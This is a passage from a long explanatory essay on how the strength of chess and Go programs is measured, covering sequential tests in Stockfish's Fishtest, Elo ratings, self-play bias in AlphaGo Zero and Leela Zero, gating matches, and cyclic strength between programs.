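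A single SPRT can accept bad changes, so the Chessprogramming Wiki's claim that it guarantees a significant result that "can be trusted" is too strong. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed changes have true strength gains equal to the test's upper bound, and the other 90 have gains equal to its lower bound. With error rates of 5 per cent, one test would pass nine or ten of the good changes and four or five of the others, so about a third of the accepted changes would be mistakes. Requiring a second pass in new games would cut the expected number of mistakes to about 0.2 and still accept about nine of the good changes.

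Unlimited retesting would undo this protection. A change with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck has a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. Stockfish's guide allows developers to combine changes that narrowly failed and test them together, but only two at a time, and only if each change is trivial.

For simplifications, which remove code, the developers want to know only that the program has not become noticeably weaker. The bounds are −1.75 and 0.25, so an exactly even score is above their midpoint of −0.75 and slowly becomes evidence for acceptance. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) records a change to Stockfish's search that passed a test with these bounds after 253,488 games, even though the changed version won 65,927 and lost 65,943.

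Bounds this narrow waste games when the difference between versions is large. In an older discussion, *sprt and margin of error*, a tester had used Stockfish's bounds of the time, −1.5 and +4.5, to compare two versions of Komodo, another chess program, one of which searched a step deeper than the other. Ajedrecista suggested bounds ten times as wide. Gary Linscott replied that the settings were meant for small improvements, and that someone expecting a gain of 60 or 70 points would probably choose others. The wiki likewise recommends 0 and 10 for most programs and narrower bounds for the strongest.

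### Are the games independent?

All these calculations assume that each game adds new information, which repeated games do not. If a 400-game match consisted of 100 different games, each played four times, a candidate of equal strength would need to win only 56 of the 100, and its chance of passing would be 13.6 per cent instead of 2.0. This matters for programs such as AlphaGo Zero, whose test games differed only through random rotations and reflections of the board. Van den Bergh saw the problem in Leela Chess Zero, where the networks repeated the same few openings in matches of about 600 games. The results measured strength in those openings, and the preferred openings changed during training.

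KataGo's test games vary in board size and rules, and the program chooses its moves with some randomness. Both make repeated games less likely, though the randomness also produces some weaker moves. Stockfish's tests start from a set of prepared positions called an opening book. Fishtest also runs a statistical check for volunteers' machines whose results differ suspiciously from the rest, since a faulty computer could distort thousands of games.

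An opening may favour one colour, so testers have the two versions play it twice with colours swapped. If White's advantage decides both games, each version gets one point and the opening gives neither a lead. For strong programs, the Chessprogramming Wiki recommends books of unbalanced openings, because these produce fewer draws.

The two games of a pair are then not independent, so Fishtest treats the pair as the unit. A version can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points from a pair, and Fishtest estimates the probability of each result. In the 78,172 games of May 2026, 64 per cent of pairs ended 1–1, and the variance of the pair scores was only about a third of what it would have been if the games had been independent. The new version's lead of 313 wins was 1.6 standard errors from an even score when the games were counted separately, which is weak evidence, and 2.6 when they were counted in pairs.

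## What does an Elo rating add to a single match?

An Elo rating adds no information to the score of a single match between two programs. A score of 55 per cent and a lead of 35 Elo points are the same result in different units. Ratings become useful with three or more players, because they put the results of different matches on one scale and predict how players who have never met would do against each other. These predictions depend on an assumption about how strength carries over from one opponent to the next, which is least reliable for versions of a single program.

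### From win rates to ratings

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The version that most programmers use assumes that odds multiply. Suppose Andrew wins 60 per cent of his games against Bob, and Bob wins 60 per cent of his against Charlie, which are odds of 3 to 2 in each case. Andrew's odds against Charlie are then 9 to 4, so he should win 69 per cent of their games.

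The rule works for any number of players if each has a single strength s, and the odds that A beats B are A's strength divided by B's. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength on a convenient scale, 400 × log₁₀ s. Dividing strengths then becomes subtracting ratings, and if A's rating is d points higher than B's, A's expected score is

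E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Elo predictions depend only on the differences between players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating of 3,000 can't be interpreted without knowing other players' ratings.

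A candidate that wins 221 of 400 games narrowly passes AlphaGo Zero's gating match. Its score of 55.25 per cent corresponds to an Elo rating 37 points above that of the current best player. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 34 Elo points either way, and this does not account for lucky candidates being more likely to pass.

### Draws compress the scale

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same algorithm. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match in each, at one minute per move. AlphaZero played Stockfish in chess, the champion program Elmo in shogi and, in Go, a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

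| Game | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | 100 |
| Shogi | 90 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 402 |
| Go | 60 | none possible | 40 | 60% | 70 |

AlphaZero lost eight games to Elmo and none to Stockfish, yet its Elo lead over Elmo is four times its lead over Stockfish. Silver and colleagues explain in a footnote that the many draws in high-level chess tend to compress the Elo scale. If a perfect player beat a strong chess program in only one game out of ten and drew the other nine, it would score 55 per cent and be rated only 35 points higher, which in Go can be an ordinary step between two versions of a network.

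A rating difference is therefore a poor guide to how convincing a result is. AlphaZero was rated 100 points above Stockfish in chess and 70 points above AlphaGo Zero in Go. Dividing the advantage over an even score by the standard deviation of one game, as Fishtest's normalised Elo does, gives 0.62 for the chess match and 0.20 for the Go match. By that measure, AlphaZero's superiority was about three times as clear in chess as in Go.

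### Updating ratings and fitting them

Chess federations adjust a player's rating as new results come in:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how much each result changes a rating. If K is 20 and a player rated 1,800 meets one rated 2,000, the weaker player has an expected score of 0.24. A win would raise that player's rating by 15.2 points and a loss would lower it by 4.8, with the opponent's rating changing by the opposite amount. If the ratings are right, the rare large gains and frequent small losses cancel out on average.

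This method gives recent games more weight than old ones, which suits people because their strength changes. But it also makes the final rating depend on the order of the games. A player who wins ten games and then loses ten ends up with a lower rating than one who loses ten and then wins ten against the same opponents. A saved checkpoint never changes, so there is no reason to give its latest games more weight.

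Programmers therefore usually calculate all the ratings together, choosing the set that makes the results of all the games most probable. With those ratings, every player's total expected score equals its actual total. If a network beats an unknown opponent that later beats several strong players, the network's rating rises even though it has played no further games. Updating ratings after each game would not make this correction. Websites that rank chatbots by users' votes fit the same kind of model.

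This method gives no finite rating difference when one side wins every game. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, and based on those games alone, a larger difference always makes the result slightly more probable. BayesElo, the program DeepMind used, avoids this problem by adding a mild assumption that players do not differ enormously. This works much like adding a few imaginary draws to the record. The assumption has little influence on the ratings when both sides win many games, but a large influence when one side wins them all.

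### AlphaGo Zero's ratings

Silver and colleagues rated the final, 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with five seconds per move. The right-hand column shows each player's predicted result against the next player in the list, based on their ratings.

| Player | Rating | Predicted score against the player below |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 86.8% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 99.8% |
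| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 96.8% |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 62.5% |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | |

The first prediction can be checked against the separate match at two hours per player. A lead of 327 points should give AlphaGo Zero about 87 wins in 100 games against AlphaGo Master, and it won 89. The agreement is good, but the check is coarse because a score of 89 in 100 games is compatible with any true difference between about 250 and 490 points. The two programs had also met in the tournament, so the match mainly shows that a result at five seconds per move carried over to much longer games. It hardly tests whether odds multiply from one opponent to the next.

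The match also helps to settle a puzzle in the paper. The formula printed there for the probability of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d ÷ 400))

where exp is the natural exponential, with base e ≈ 2.718. For a difference of 200 points this gives 62 per cent, but the caption to the paper's own chart of the ratings states that 200 points correspond to 75 per cent. With base 10 instead of e, the formula gives 76. For AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master, the printed version would predict only 69 wins, and a player with that chance would almost never reach 89. The slip is therefore probably in the printed formula and not in the ratings.

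Larger rating differences are harder to check. AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee is 1,446 points, which corresponds to one loss in about 4,100 games. Its 100–0 win can't confirm this, since a player who lost 3 per cent of the time would still win 100 in a row in about one match out of 20. The win alone supports a lead of about 600 points, and the rest depends on the model, on BayesElo's starting assumption and on games against other opponents. The network without search is rated 2,130 points below the full program, which, taken literally, means it would win one game in about 200,000. That gap is better read as a sign that the network is far weaker, rather than as a forecast of how often it would win.

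### Self-play bias

The Elo model assumes that odds multiply, but they don't always. In *LZ's progression*, the forum thread about Leela Zero, a member called dfan gave a counterexample. Alice, Bob and Carol play a game in which the higher number wins. Alice picks a random whole number from 1 to 100, Bob from 51 to 150, and Carol from 101 to 200. Counting ties as half a win, Bob scores 87.5 per cent against Alice, and Carol scores the same against Bob. Both are odds of 7 to 1, so the model gives Carol odds of 49 to 1 against Alice, or 98 per cent, but Carol always wins because her lowest number is higher than Alice's highest.

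Here the chain underestimates the difference, but chains of versions from one self-play program tend to overestimate it. In the same thread, before ez4u criticised the shortness of Leela Zero's gating matches, a member called Vargo combined the results of 11 successive matches from April and May 2018. In each, a new network had beaten the one before, with an average score of about 56 per cent. Multiplying the odds gave the newest network a predicted score of 93.24 per cent against the oldest. Vargo then played the two against each other for 100 games, with 3,201 visits per move, and the newest network won 78.

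The chain of 11 gating matches implied a gain of 456 rating points, but the direct match showed 220. The true gain is at most about 310 points, even with a generous margin of error for the direct match, whose 100 games Vargo thought might be too few. Random errors in the gating matches would partly cancel out, typically leaving a total error of only about 56 points, so most of the excess must come from errors in the same direction.

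Selection is one such error, because networks that pass a gating match tend to look better than they are. In the earlier example, a measured 56 per cent meant a true rate of a little over 52. Eleven steps at that true rate add up to about 180 points, close to what Vargo found. The spread of strengths assumed in the example is only a guess, but the example shows that luck in passing the test could explain the whole shortfall.

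The other error would remain even in matches of unlimited length. A candidate learns from its predecessor's games, so it may learn to beat that predecessor in particular. Suppose the current best plays a faulty opening in a third of its games, and a candidate learns to win all of those games but is otherwise no better. The candidate will score 67 per cent, a gain of 120 points, but it will have gained nothing against an opponent that never plays the opening. Bill Spight, another member of the forum, argued more generally that Go players have several skills at different levels, so he would expect the true odds to be lower than the product. In the extreme case strength is cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and a system that gives each player a single rating cannot express this.

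A match against an opponent from outside the chain can reveal the problem. In the same month, a member called jokkebk compared two Leela Zero networks, numbers 132 and 136, by their results against a stronger network from Facebook's ELF project. In Leela Zero's own matches, the later network was 150 points better. ELF had won 93 per cent of its games against network 132, so it should have won about 85 per cent against 136, but it won 94 per cent. jokkebk didn't give the number of games, and mentioned both chance and a recent change in the playing conditions as possible causes. But the result at least suggests that most of those 150 points didn't help against ELF.

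By then Leela Zero's public chart had risen about 11,000 points since training began. Taken literally, that rise means the newest network would be favored over the first by more than 10²⁷ to 1. ez4u called the chart "just cute PR" and said that checking the real change would require matches between networks much further apart.

When Silver and colleagues at DeepMind calculated the tournament ratings, they included AlphaGo Fan's games against Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee's games against Lee Sedol, because the ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". They also fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs by other developers at previously published values. For the ratings during training, they added games against opponents with known ratings.

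Anchoring of this kind connects the scale to human players, but only weakly. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. The best estimate from that score is that the program was 241 points stronger, but the 95 per cent range runs from about 160 points weaker to more than 900 points stronger. The calculation includes no human games above AlphaGo Lee, so AlphaGo Zero's last 1,446 points come entirely from games between programs. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins against professionals are an independent sign that the strongest programs had moved far beyond human players. But a 60–0 score would be unsurprising for any lead above about 500 points, so it doesn't show whether the lead was 600 points or 1,300.

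### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

A handicap can make such a contest close enough that both sides win games. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had Black and began each game with two stones on the board. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he resigned the first game after 245 moves, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

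Two stones are worth about 18 points of territory, and The Korea Times puts Black's estimated chance of winning at the start at 99 per cent. If Shin could have used his advantage as well as that estimate assumes, he would have had only a 3 per cent chance of losing any of the three games, so his defeat in the first fits the general view that KataGo is the stronger player. Shin agreed with that view. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", and that three stones would give him the advantage.

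The result makes it hard to believe that Shin needed six stones, as some analysts had suggested he might, at least under the conditions of this match. With a 2 per cent chance in each two-stone game, he would have won two or more out of three only about once in 850 attempts. It is much less certain that two stones make the contest even, since a player with a 25 per cent chance in each game would win such a series about one time in six. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with two stones, and after the match he said he still could not be confident of doing so consistently.

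Elo ratings measure how reliably a player wins, not by how much. A player who can nearly always gain ten points on an opponent will win almost every even game, so the rating difference will be enormous, even though a few extra stones would cancel it. The 18-point handicap in the match is therefore compatible with the programs supposedly being 1,000 or more rating points above any human, but it contradicts the idea that such a difference must also be very large on the board.

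The conditions favoured Shin in some ways. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, reports that he had five hours per game plus 30 seconds for each further move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while he thought. KataGo still searched a lot, at a reported 26,000 variations per move (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*). If these are visits, that is about 16 times as many as in AlphaGo Zero's gating matches. Shin also thought KataGo was "too perfect" because it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. Strong humans giving a handicap usually set traps and complicate the game, so KataGo may have been less effective in these games than its strength in even games would suggest.

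Shin spent months studying KataGo in particular. In the first game, he did not expect KataGo's second move, and he told Son that it made a month of preparation useless. In the second game, he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. A rating averages over such effects because it does not account for what one player knows about another.

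The human standard also changes over time. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, said humans would have struggled even with three stones if they had not spent the past ten years learning, much of it by training with AI. Lee Sedol's 2016 games connect AlphaGo's ratings to a human champion who had not trained that way, so "human level" on that scale is lower than it would be if DeepMind had played the same match against Shin in 2026.

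## Why could AlphaZero drop the test match?

In December 2017, within months of publishing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind described AlphaZero, which no longer tested new networks before using them. AlphaZero keeps a single network, updates it continually, and always uses the latest version to play the next training games. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues describe the change as "omitting the evaluation step and the selection of best player". They note that AlphaZero does not have to wait for an iteration to finish, but give no other reason for dropping the test.

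AlphaZero learned well without a test match. Starting from random play, it overtook Stockfish after 4 hours of training in chess, Elmo after less than 2 hours in shogi and AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours in Go, judged by ratings at one second per move. A program of this kind can therefore reach a superhuman level without a test match, but it is harder to say whether one would have made the training faster, slower or more reliable.

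Dropping the test also changed less than it might seem, because AlphaGo Zero had kept training candidates that failed it. AlphaZero generated its training games with the newest network instead of the newest one that had passed the test.

### How the network improves without a gate

Suppose in some position the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3, but B is better. The search looks mostly at A at first, but shifts to B as it finds strong replies to A. If B ends up with 600 of the 800 simulations, the training target is 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A, and training moves the network's policy towards those numbers. The next search of a similar position starts from a better guess and can explore the better line more deeply.

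The search evaluates moves with the same network it is supposed to improve, a problem Samuel also faced. It can still do better than the network alone because it looks at the positions a move leads to and averages many evaluations of them. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging tends to cancel out the network's errors, whereas minimax passes the largest error up to the move being considered. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the score given by the rules instead of the network's estimate.

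Averaging doesn't help if the network misjudges a whole type of position in the same direction, but the results of finished games can correct that. Suppose the network overrates a corner position and gives Black a 70 per cent chance of winning, which is a value of 0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1. Since the same network plays both sides, Black will often aim for this position. If Black then wins only 45 per cent of those games, the results average −0.1, and training pulls the value down towards that figure. An error that influences the choice of moves more strongly therefore produces more games that can correct it. The correction is less reliable if the network also handles the position badly later in the game, because the results will reflect those mistakes too.

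AlphaGo Zero used game results as training labels and, in its three-day run, also used them to decide some 700 gating matches. AlphaZero used results only as labels, taken from 21 million games in Go and 44 million in chess. Every position is labeled with the result of its game, so when a losing player wins because of the opponent's late blunder, all of that player's earlier bad positions are wrongly labeled as wins. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* points out that the value estimate has only one noisy result per game to learn from, however many positions the game contains. Over millions of games, much of this noise averages out, and any single result has little effect.

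None of these labels compares two networks, so AlphaZero's training doesn't establish that each version is stronger than the last. But each update shifts the policy towards better moves and the value towards actual results, so later versions should be stronger on average, even if some are weaker than their predecessors.

This only works if the search improves on the network. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a short search usually stays close to the network's own policy, so the policy learns little from it. A long search gives better moves to learn from but leaves time for fewer games, and so fewer results. KataGo therefore ran a full search on only a quarter of its turns, limited to 600 positions at first and 1,000 later. On the other turns it ran a quick search, limited to 100 positions and later 200, and did not use those turns for training. In training runs of about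 two days, a version with a fixed limit ended 87 Elo points weaker. The paper estimates that training to that level took 1.37 times as long with the fixed limit.

Exploration causes a related problem. KataGo's search gives some visits to moves it tries at random, and most of those moves are bad. If these visits counted in the training targets, the policy would learn to predict bad moves, so KataGo subtracts most of them afterwards. A run without the forced visits and the subtraction ended 53 points weaker. These differences came from the quality of the moves the network learned to imitate, not from a gate.

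### What the gate protected against

An update can still make a network worse. Training may overshoot if the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is too high. The network may overfit, matching peculiarities of the games it trains on and becoming less accurate elsewhere. It may also get worse at positions that no longer occur in recent games. A gate can keep such a network from playing the training games if the damage shows in its results against the current best network.

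AlphaZero had some protection without a test match because it trained on many past games at once. Silver and colleagues state that settings they don't mention are the same as AlphaGo Zero's, which would mean it trained on the latest 500,000 games. In Go, AlphaZero played about 30 games per training step. If the network played badly for 1,000 steps, the games from that period would make up only about 6 per cent of its training data, and the rest would come from earlier, better versions. If it played badly for about 17,000 steps, however, those games would make up all of the training data.

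The Leela Chess Zero project had trouble with overfitting in March 2018. In the discussion under Linscott's announcement of the project's lenient threshold, a participant, jkiliani, thought that network 58 had most likely overfit. The project lowered the learning rate in stages during each round of training and saved one network at the end, which usually gave faster progress but sometimes produced an overfit network. When network 59 also seemed to overfit a little, the project changed the schedule again. Leela Zero, by contrast, kept the learning rate constant within each round, saved networks at several points and relied on its 55 per cent gate to reject any that had overfit. A test match can be useful even if it isn't used to select networks, because developers can learn from a heavy defeat that something has gone wrong.

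### AlphaZero's match with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, winning 31 of its 50 games as White and 29 of 50 as Black. An equally strong player would win 60 or more only about 3 per cent of the time, so AlphaZero was probably stronger. Its true win rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 69 per cent. The match is good evidence that a network trained without a gate can be at least as strong as one trained with it, but not that removing the gate helped, because DeepMind changed much else at the same time.

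| | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | AlphaZero in Go |
|---|---|---|
| Network playing the training games | Latest to pass the gate | Latest |
| Training games | 4.9 million | 21 million |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 800 |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Positions per step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Training time | About 72 hours | 34 hours |
| Rotations and reflections of the board | Used | Not used |
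| Search settings | Tuned automatically | Shared with chess and shogi, except for the noise |

AlphaZero trained on twice as many positions as AlphaGo Zero, drawn from more than four times as many games, and the extra data should have helped it. If the games were equally long, it also used about twice as many simulations in total. It finished in half the time because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips played the games and 64 newer ones trained the network, whereas DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero's network on graphics processors.

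Other changes probably made AlphaZero weaker at Go. AlphaGo Zero rotated and reflected the board during both search and training, which turned each training position into eight. Chess and shogi don't have these symmetries, so AlphaZero didn't use them in any of the three games. We can't tell from the final score how much each change contributed. Removing the gate may have helped, made no difference, or done some harm that the extra data outweighed.

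A fuller evaluation a year later has the same problem. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. This time the training for Go took 13 days, and AlphaZero needed 30 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, so it was evidently a different training run from the one in the preprint.

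### Looser gates in later projects

Leela Zero's volunteers had set up their gate before the AlphaZero preprint appeared, and they kept it. Leela Chess Zero's developers replaced their 55 per cent rule with one that accepted a new network if it was no more than 50 Elo points weaker than the current one. jkiliani explained that a network should play the moves it has just learned as soon as possible, so that the resulting games can confirm or correct them. A strict gate delays this because an older network keeps playing the games.

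Another participant, kostuek, shared Van den Bergh's concern about dead ends, and compared a network that may never become weaker to a climber who refuses to go down and gets stuck on the first small hill. The comparison fits a project that discards rejected networks. It fits AlphaGo Zero less well, because its weights could get worse and then improve even while the gate was rejecting them. The gate kept the network from generating self-play games during that weaker period.

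Lyudmil Antonov objected to the lenient rule by comparing it to natural selection. Harmful mutations are much more common than useful ones, so a population that keeps them all will degenerate. He pointed to three deep troughs in the project's progress chart, which together took about 30 networks to recover from. Dorus Peelen replied that the networks were "trained" and not "bred". Mutations are random, but training steers a network toward the moves that the search preferred, so later networks should generally improve even if no one removes the failures. This is the main reason a gate matters less here than it would in blind trial and error.

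The evidence about those troughs was poor. On the chart, network 92 was about 130 points below network 83, but in a direct match it was 20 points ahead. kostuek then matched network 94 against network 83, using an opening book, and found the newer one about 40 points behind after 64 games, with a margin of error of about 85 points either way. The margin for the first match would be nearly 30 points if it had the usual 600 or so games. The first match makes a drop of 130 points unlikely, but neither match shows clear progress over about ten networks.

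Antonov also contrasted the troughs with the smoother charts of Leela Zero and AlphaZero, which Antonov thought were smoother because those projects did not use failed networks. This was wrong for AlphaZero, which had no gate. Leela Zero's chart would look smooth anyway if it showed only networks that had won their matches.

On 7 April, a user asked why a network more than 100 points weaker than its predecessor was in use. Linscott said that he had lowered the limit to −150 points, equivalent to a score of about 30 per cent, because repeated openings made the match results unrepresentative. With this limit, the gate could reject a broken network but did little to distinguish between sound ones.

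KataGo kept its rule of 100 wins in 200 games through the 2019 run, using two of at most 28 graphics processors for the matches. It still used two of about 46 for gating games in the run that ended in June 2020, according to its record of earlier runs. But the gate is optional in *Selfplay Training*, KataGo's instructions for people who want to train their own networks. The instructions say that "the whole loop works perfectly fine without it" and that leaving it out is faster and saves computing power. They suggest using it at first, to help with debugging and to check that the network is getting stronger.

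*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) describes two runs of a Go program based on Leela Zero's code, both on a 9 × 9 board. In the first, each new network automatically replaced the last after about 2,000 games. In the second, the developers saved ten networks in each round, matched each against the previous network and kept the one that did best. They found it unclear whether this "weak gating" improved learning, but it seemed to reduce the swings in strength from one network to the next.

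According to the project's online documentation, SAI (2019), these matches lasted only 50 games, and the best of the ten candidates replaced the current network even if it had won less than half its games. Such short matches can't identify the strongest candidate. If all ten were as strong as the current network, the luckiest would win about 61 per cent of its games on average. But a candidate with a true win rate of 30 per cent would almost never finish first, and the project's stated aim was only to avoid very bad networks.

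SAI's two runs come closest to a test of gating, but they were not a controlled comparison. There was only one run of each kind, the developers changed the training settings several times during both, and the networks differed slightly in design. In KataGo's better-controlled experiments, six components of the program were removed or replaced one at a time, but the gate was not among them. The AlphaZero and KataGo papers and the accounts from Leela Chess Zero and SAI include no controlled comparison of training with and without a gate. A proper test would repeat both kinds of training several times with the same settings and the same total amount of computation, including the matches, and then play the final networks against outside opponents.

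### Where people still compare networks

DeepMind continued to measure AlphaZero's strength after removing the gate. It ran tournaments among versions from different stages of training, along with Stockfish, Elmo or AlphaGo Lee, and calculated ratings from the results. The researchers used those games to check whether the training was working, but not to choose which network played the next training game.

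KataGo's public training run, which began in November 2020, also plays separate games to rate its networks. By autumn 2026 it had produced 958 networks from 106 million training games and had played 2.1 million rating games. The project's website mentions no gating match, but it does name a "strongest confidently-rated" network. The site subtracts twice the standard deviation from each network's rating and picks the highest result, according to *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* by KataGo's author, lightvector. A network rated 13,200 with a standard deviation of 10 would therefore rank above a new one rated 13,230 with a standard deviation of 40. lightvector says the purpose is to find a reliably good network, even if it isn't quite the strongest.

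KataGo's developers have been more careful when a successor differs in more than its amount of training. While a 60-block network was in development, lightvector said it was not yet strong enough to replace the 40-block one, given how much more computation it needed. The project switched its training games to the larger network in January 2022. In the 2019 run, the project had switched to each larger network when its average loss caught up with the smaller network's. Loss was a more reasonable guide here than in comparisons with human play, because both networks were learning from the same games.

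In August 2026 the public run began to switch to transformers, a different type of network. The developers had already released transformers for general use, describing them as stronger and more efficient than the earlier models, and had then waited for enough volunteers to install software that could run them. In September they reported that training was fast and healthy, but the transformers were probably still weaker than they should be because of problems in training.

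AlphaZero's success shows that a program does not need to confirm that each new checkpoint is stronger when it is mostly the same network with a little more training. The network learns from the better moves found by search and from the result of each game, which is determined by the rules. But more training on the old network gives no reason to expect a larger or different one to be stronger or worth the extra computation. KataGo's developers still compared networks when deciding whether to make that kind of change.

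## Does beating the last version mean being better?

Suppose a program can only play rock, paper or scissors, and each round of training finds the choice that beats the current best. Starting from rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every candidate wins its gating match by 400 games to 0, so a chart of the cumulative gains rises forever, even though the program returns to the same choice every three versions. A rating system fitted to all the results rates the three choices equally, because each beats one of the others and loses to the other. The equal ratings correctly show no overall progress, but they wrongly predict that rock and paper are evenly matched, when paper always beats rock.

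Testing a new version against the last one assumes that strength is transitive, so that a version that beats its predecessor is also better than all earlier versions. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that self-play makes the same assumption. It fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, where strength is purely cyclic. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), real games tend to have both a transitive and a cyclic part.

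In a hybrid game, a gating match can't separate the effect of general strength from the effect of style. A hypothetical program has three styles that beat each other in a circle, each by 15 percentage points. Every new version moves on to the next style, and its general strength also changes a little. The table shows a version's score against earlier ones.

| General change per version | Against the last version | Against the version two back | Against the version three back |
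|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points better | 68% | 41% | 59% |
| No change | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| 3 points worse | 62% | 29% | 41% |

The first row contains both real progress and a cycle. The program beats its version of three steps ago, which had the same style, but loses to its version of two steps ago. Multiplying the odds from three 68 per cent scores would predict a score of 91 per cent against the version of three steps ago, but the true score is 59 per cent. In the last row the program gets steadily worse, yet each candidate would pass AlphaGo Zero's gate more than 99 per cent of the time.

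Cycles can arise even when each individual ranking is consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three judges. From best to worst, one ranks three options a, b, c, another b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Two of the three judges therefore prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Similarly, three Go programs could have a clear but different order of strength in each of three openings, and still beat each other in a circle over a match that used all three openings.

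### Splitting a table of results

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to separate the two parts. Let Aᵢⱼ be player i's win rate against player j minus 50 per cent, so that Aⱼᵢ is the same number with the opposite sign. With n players, the rating of player i is its average over the whole table, counting zero for a game against itself:

rᵢ = (Aᵢ₁ + Aᵢ₂ + … + Aᵢₙ) ÷ n

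The transitive part of a result is the difference in ratings, rᵢ − rⱼ, and the cyclic part is whatever remains:

cyclic part = Aᵢⱼ − (rᵢ − rⱼ)

The cyclic parts of each player's results add up to zero, so a player that does better than its rating predicts against some opponents must do worse against others. Every table can be split this way, and *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that the split is unique. The formula recovers the 3 points of progress per version and the 15 points due to style when applied to the first three versions in the top row above.

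Balduzzi and colleagues also examine a cycle among real Go programs, which Tuyls and others had pointed out in an earlier paper. A variant of AlphaGo using its value network won 70 per cent of its games against one using its policy network. The policy variant won every game against Zen, another program, and Zen won 60 per cent of its games against the value variant. Their ratings are +10 points for the policy variant, +3.3 for the value variant and −13.3 for Zen.

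| Pairing | Result above 50% | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | +20 | −6.7 | +26.7 |
| Policy variant against Zen | +50 | +23.3 | +26.7 |
| Zen against value variant | +10 | −16.7 | +26.7 |

Rating differences sum to zero around a loop, so with three players the cyclic part is the average of the three advantages. Here it is larger than any of the rating differences, and the ratings alone would predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. The Elo ratings that Balduzzi and colleagues fitted to eight programs, including these three, also got two wrong. If the value variant had been the current best and Zen the candidate, Zen would probably have passed a 55 per cent gate, despite having the lowest rating and losing every game to the policy variant.

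Zen's 60 per cent score is the weakest evidence for this cycle. In a 20-game match, a player as strong as its opponent would score at least that well about one time in four, so the cycle is convincing only if the figure comes from a much longer match.

Balduzzi and colleagues usually apply the split to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), instead of win rates. The Elo model then fits a table exactly if the log-odds around every loop of three players add up to zero. Win rates are easier to use here because the log-odds of a 100 per cent score are infinite.

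The name "cyclic part" can mislead, because it covers everything a single rating doesn't explain. In dfan's number-picking game from the Leela Zero forum, Alice, Bob and Carol have a clear order of strength, but the formula still gives a cyclic part of 8.3 points. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes this objection in its subtitle, which describes real-world games as transitive but not additive. A table of results can therefore rank players clearly without fitting the Elo model.

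Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that an actual cycle appears when the cyclic part outweighs the transitive one. In the Go table, a cyclic part below 16.7 points would have left Zen losing to the value variant, and there would have been no cycle. Random error also gives almost any real table some cyclic part, so showing that a single rating per player doesn't fit requires a statistical test such as theirs.

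### Ratings that allow for cycles

One solution, the multidimensional Elo of Balduzzi and colleagues, gives each player two coordinates, x and y, as well as a rating, and adds xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ to the rating difference when predicting a result. For the three Go programs it predicted scores of 72, 98 and 55 per cent, close to the actual 70, 100 and 60. But eight programs have only 28 pairings, so a model with three numbers per player should fit them better than a model with one, even if it predicts new matches no better.

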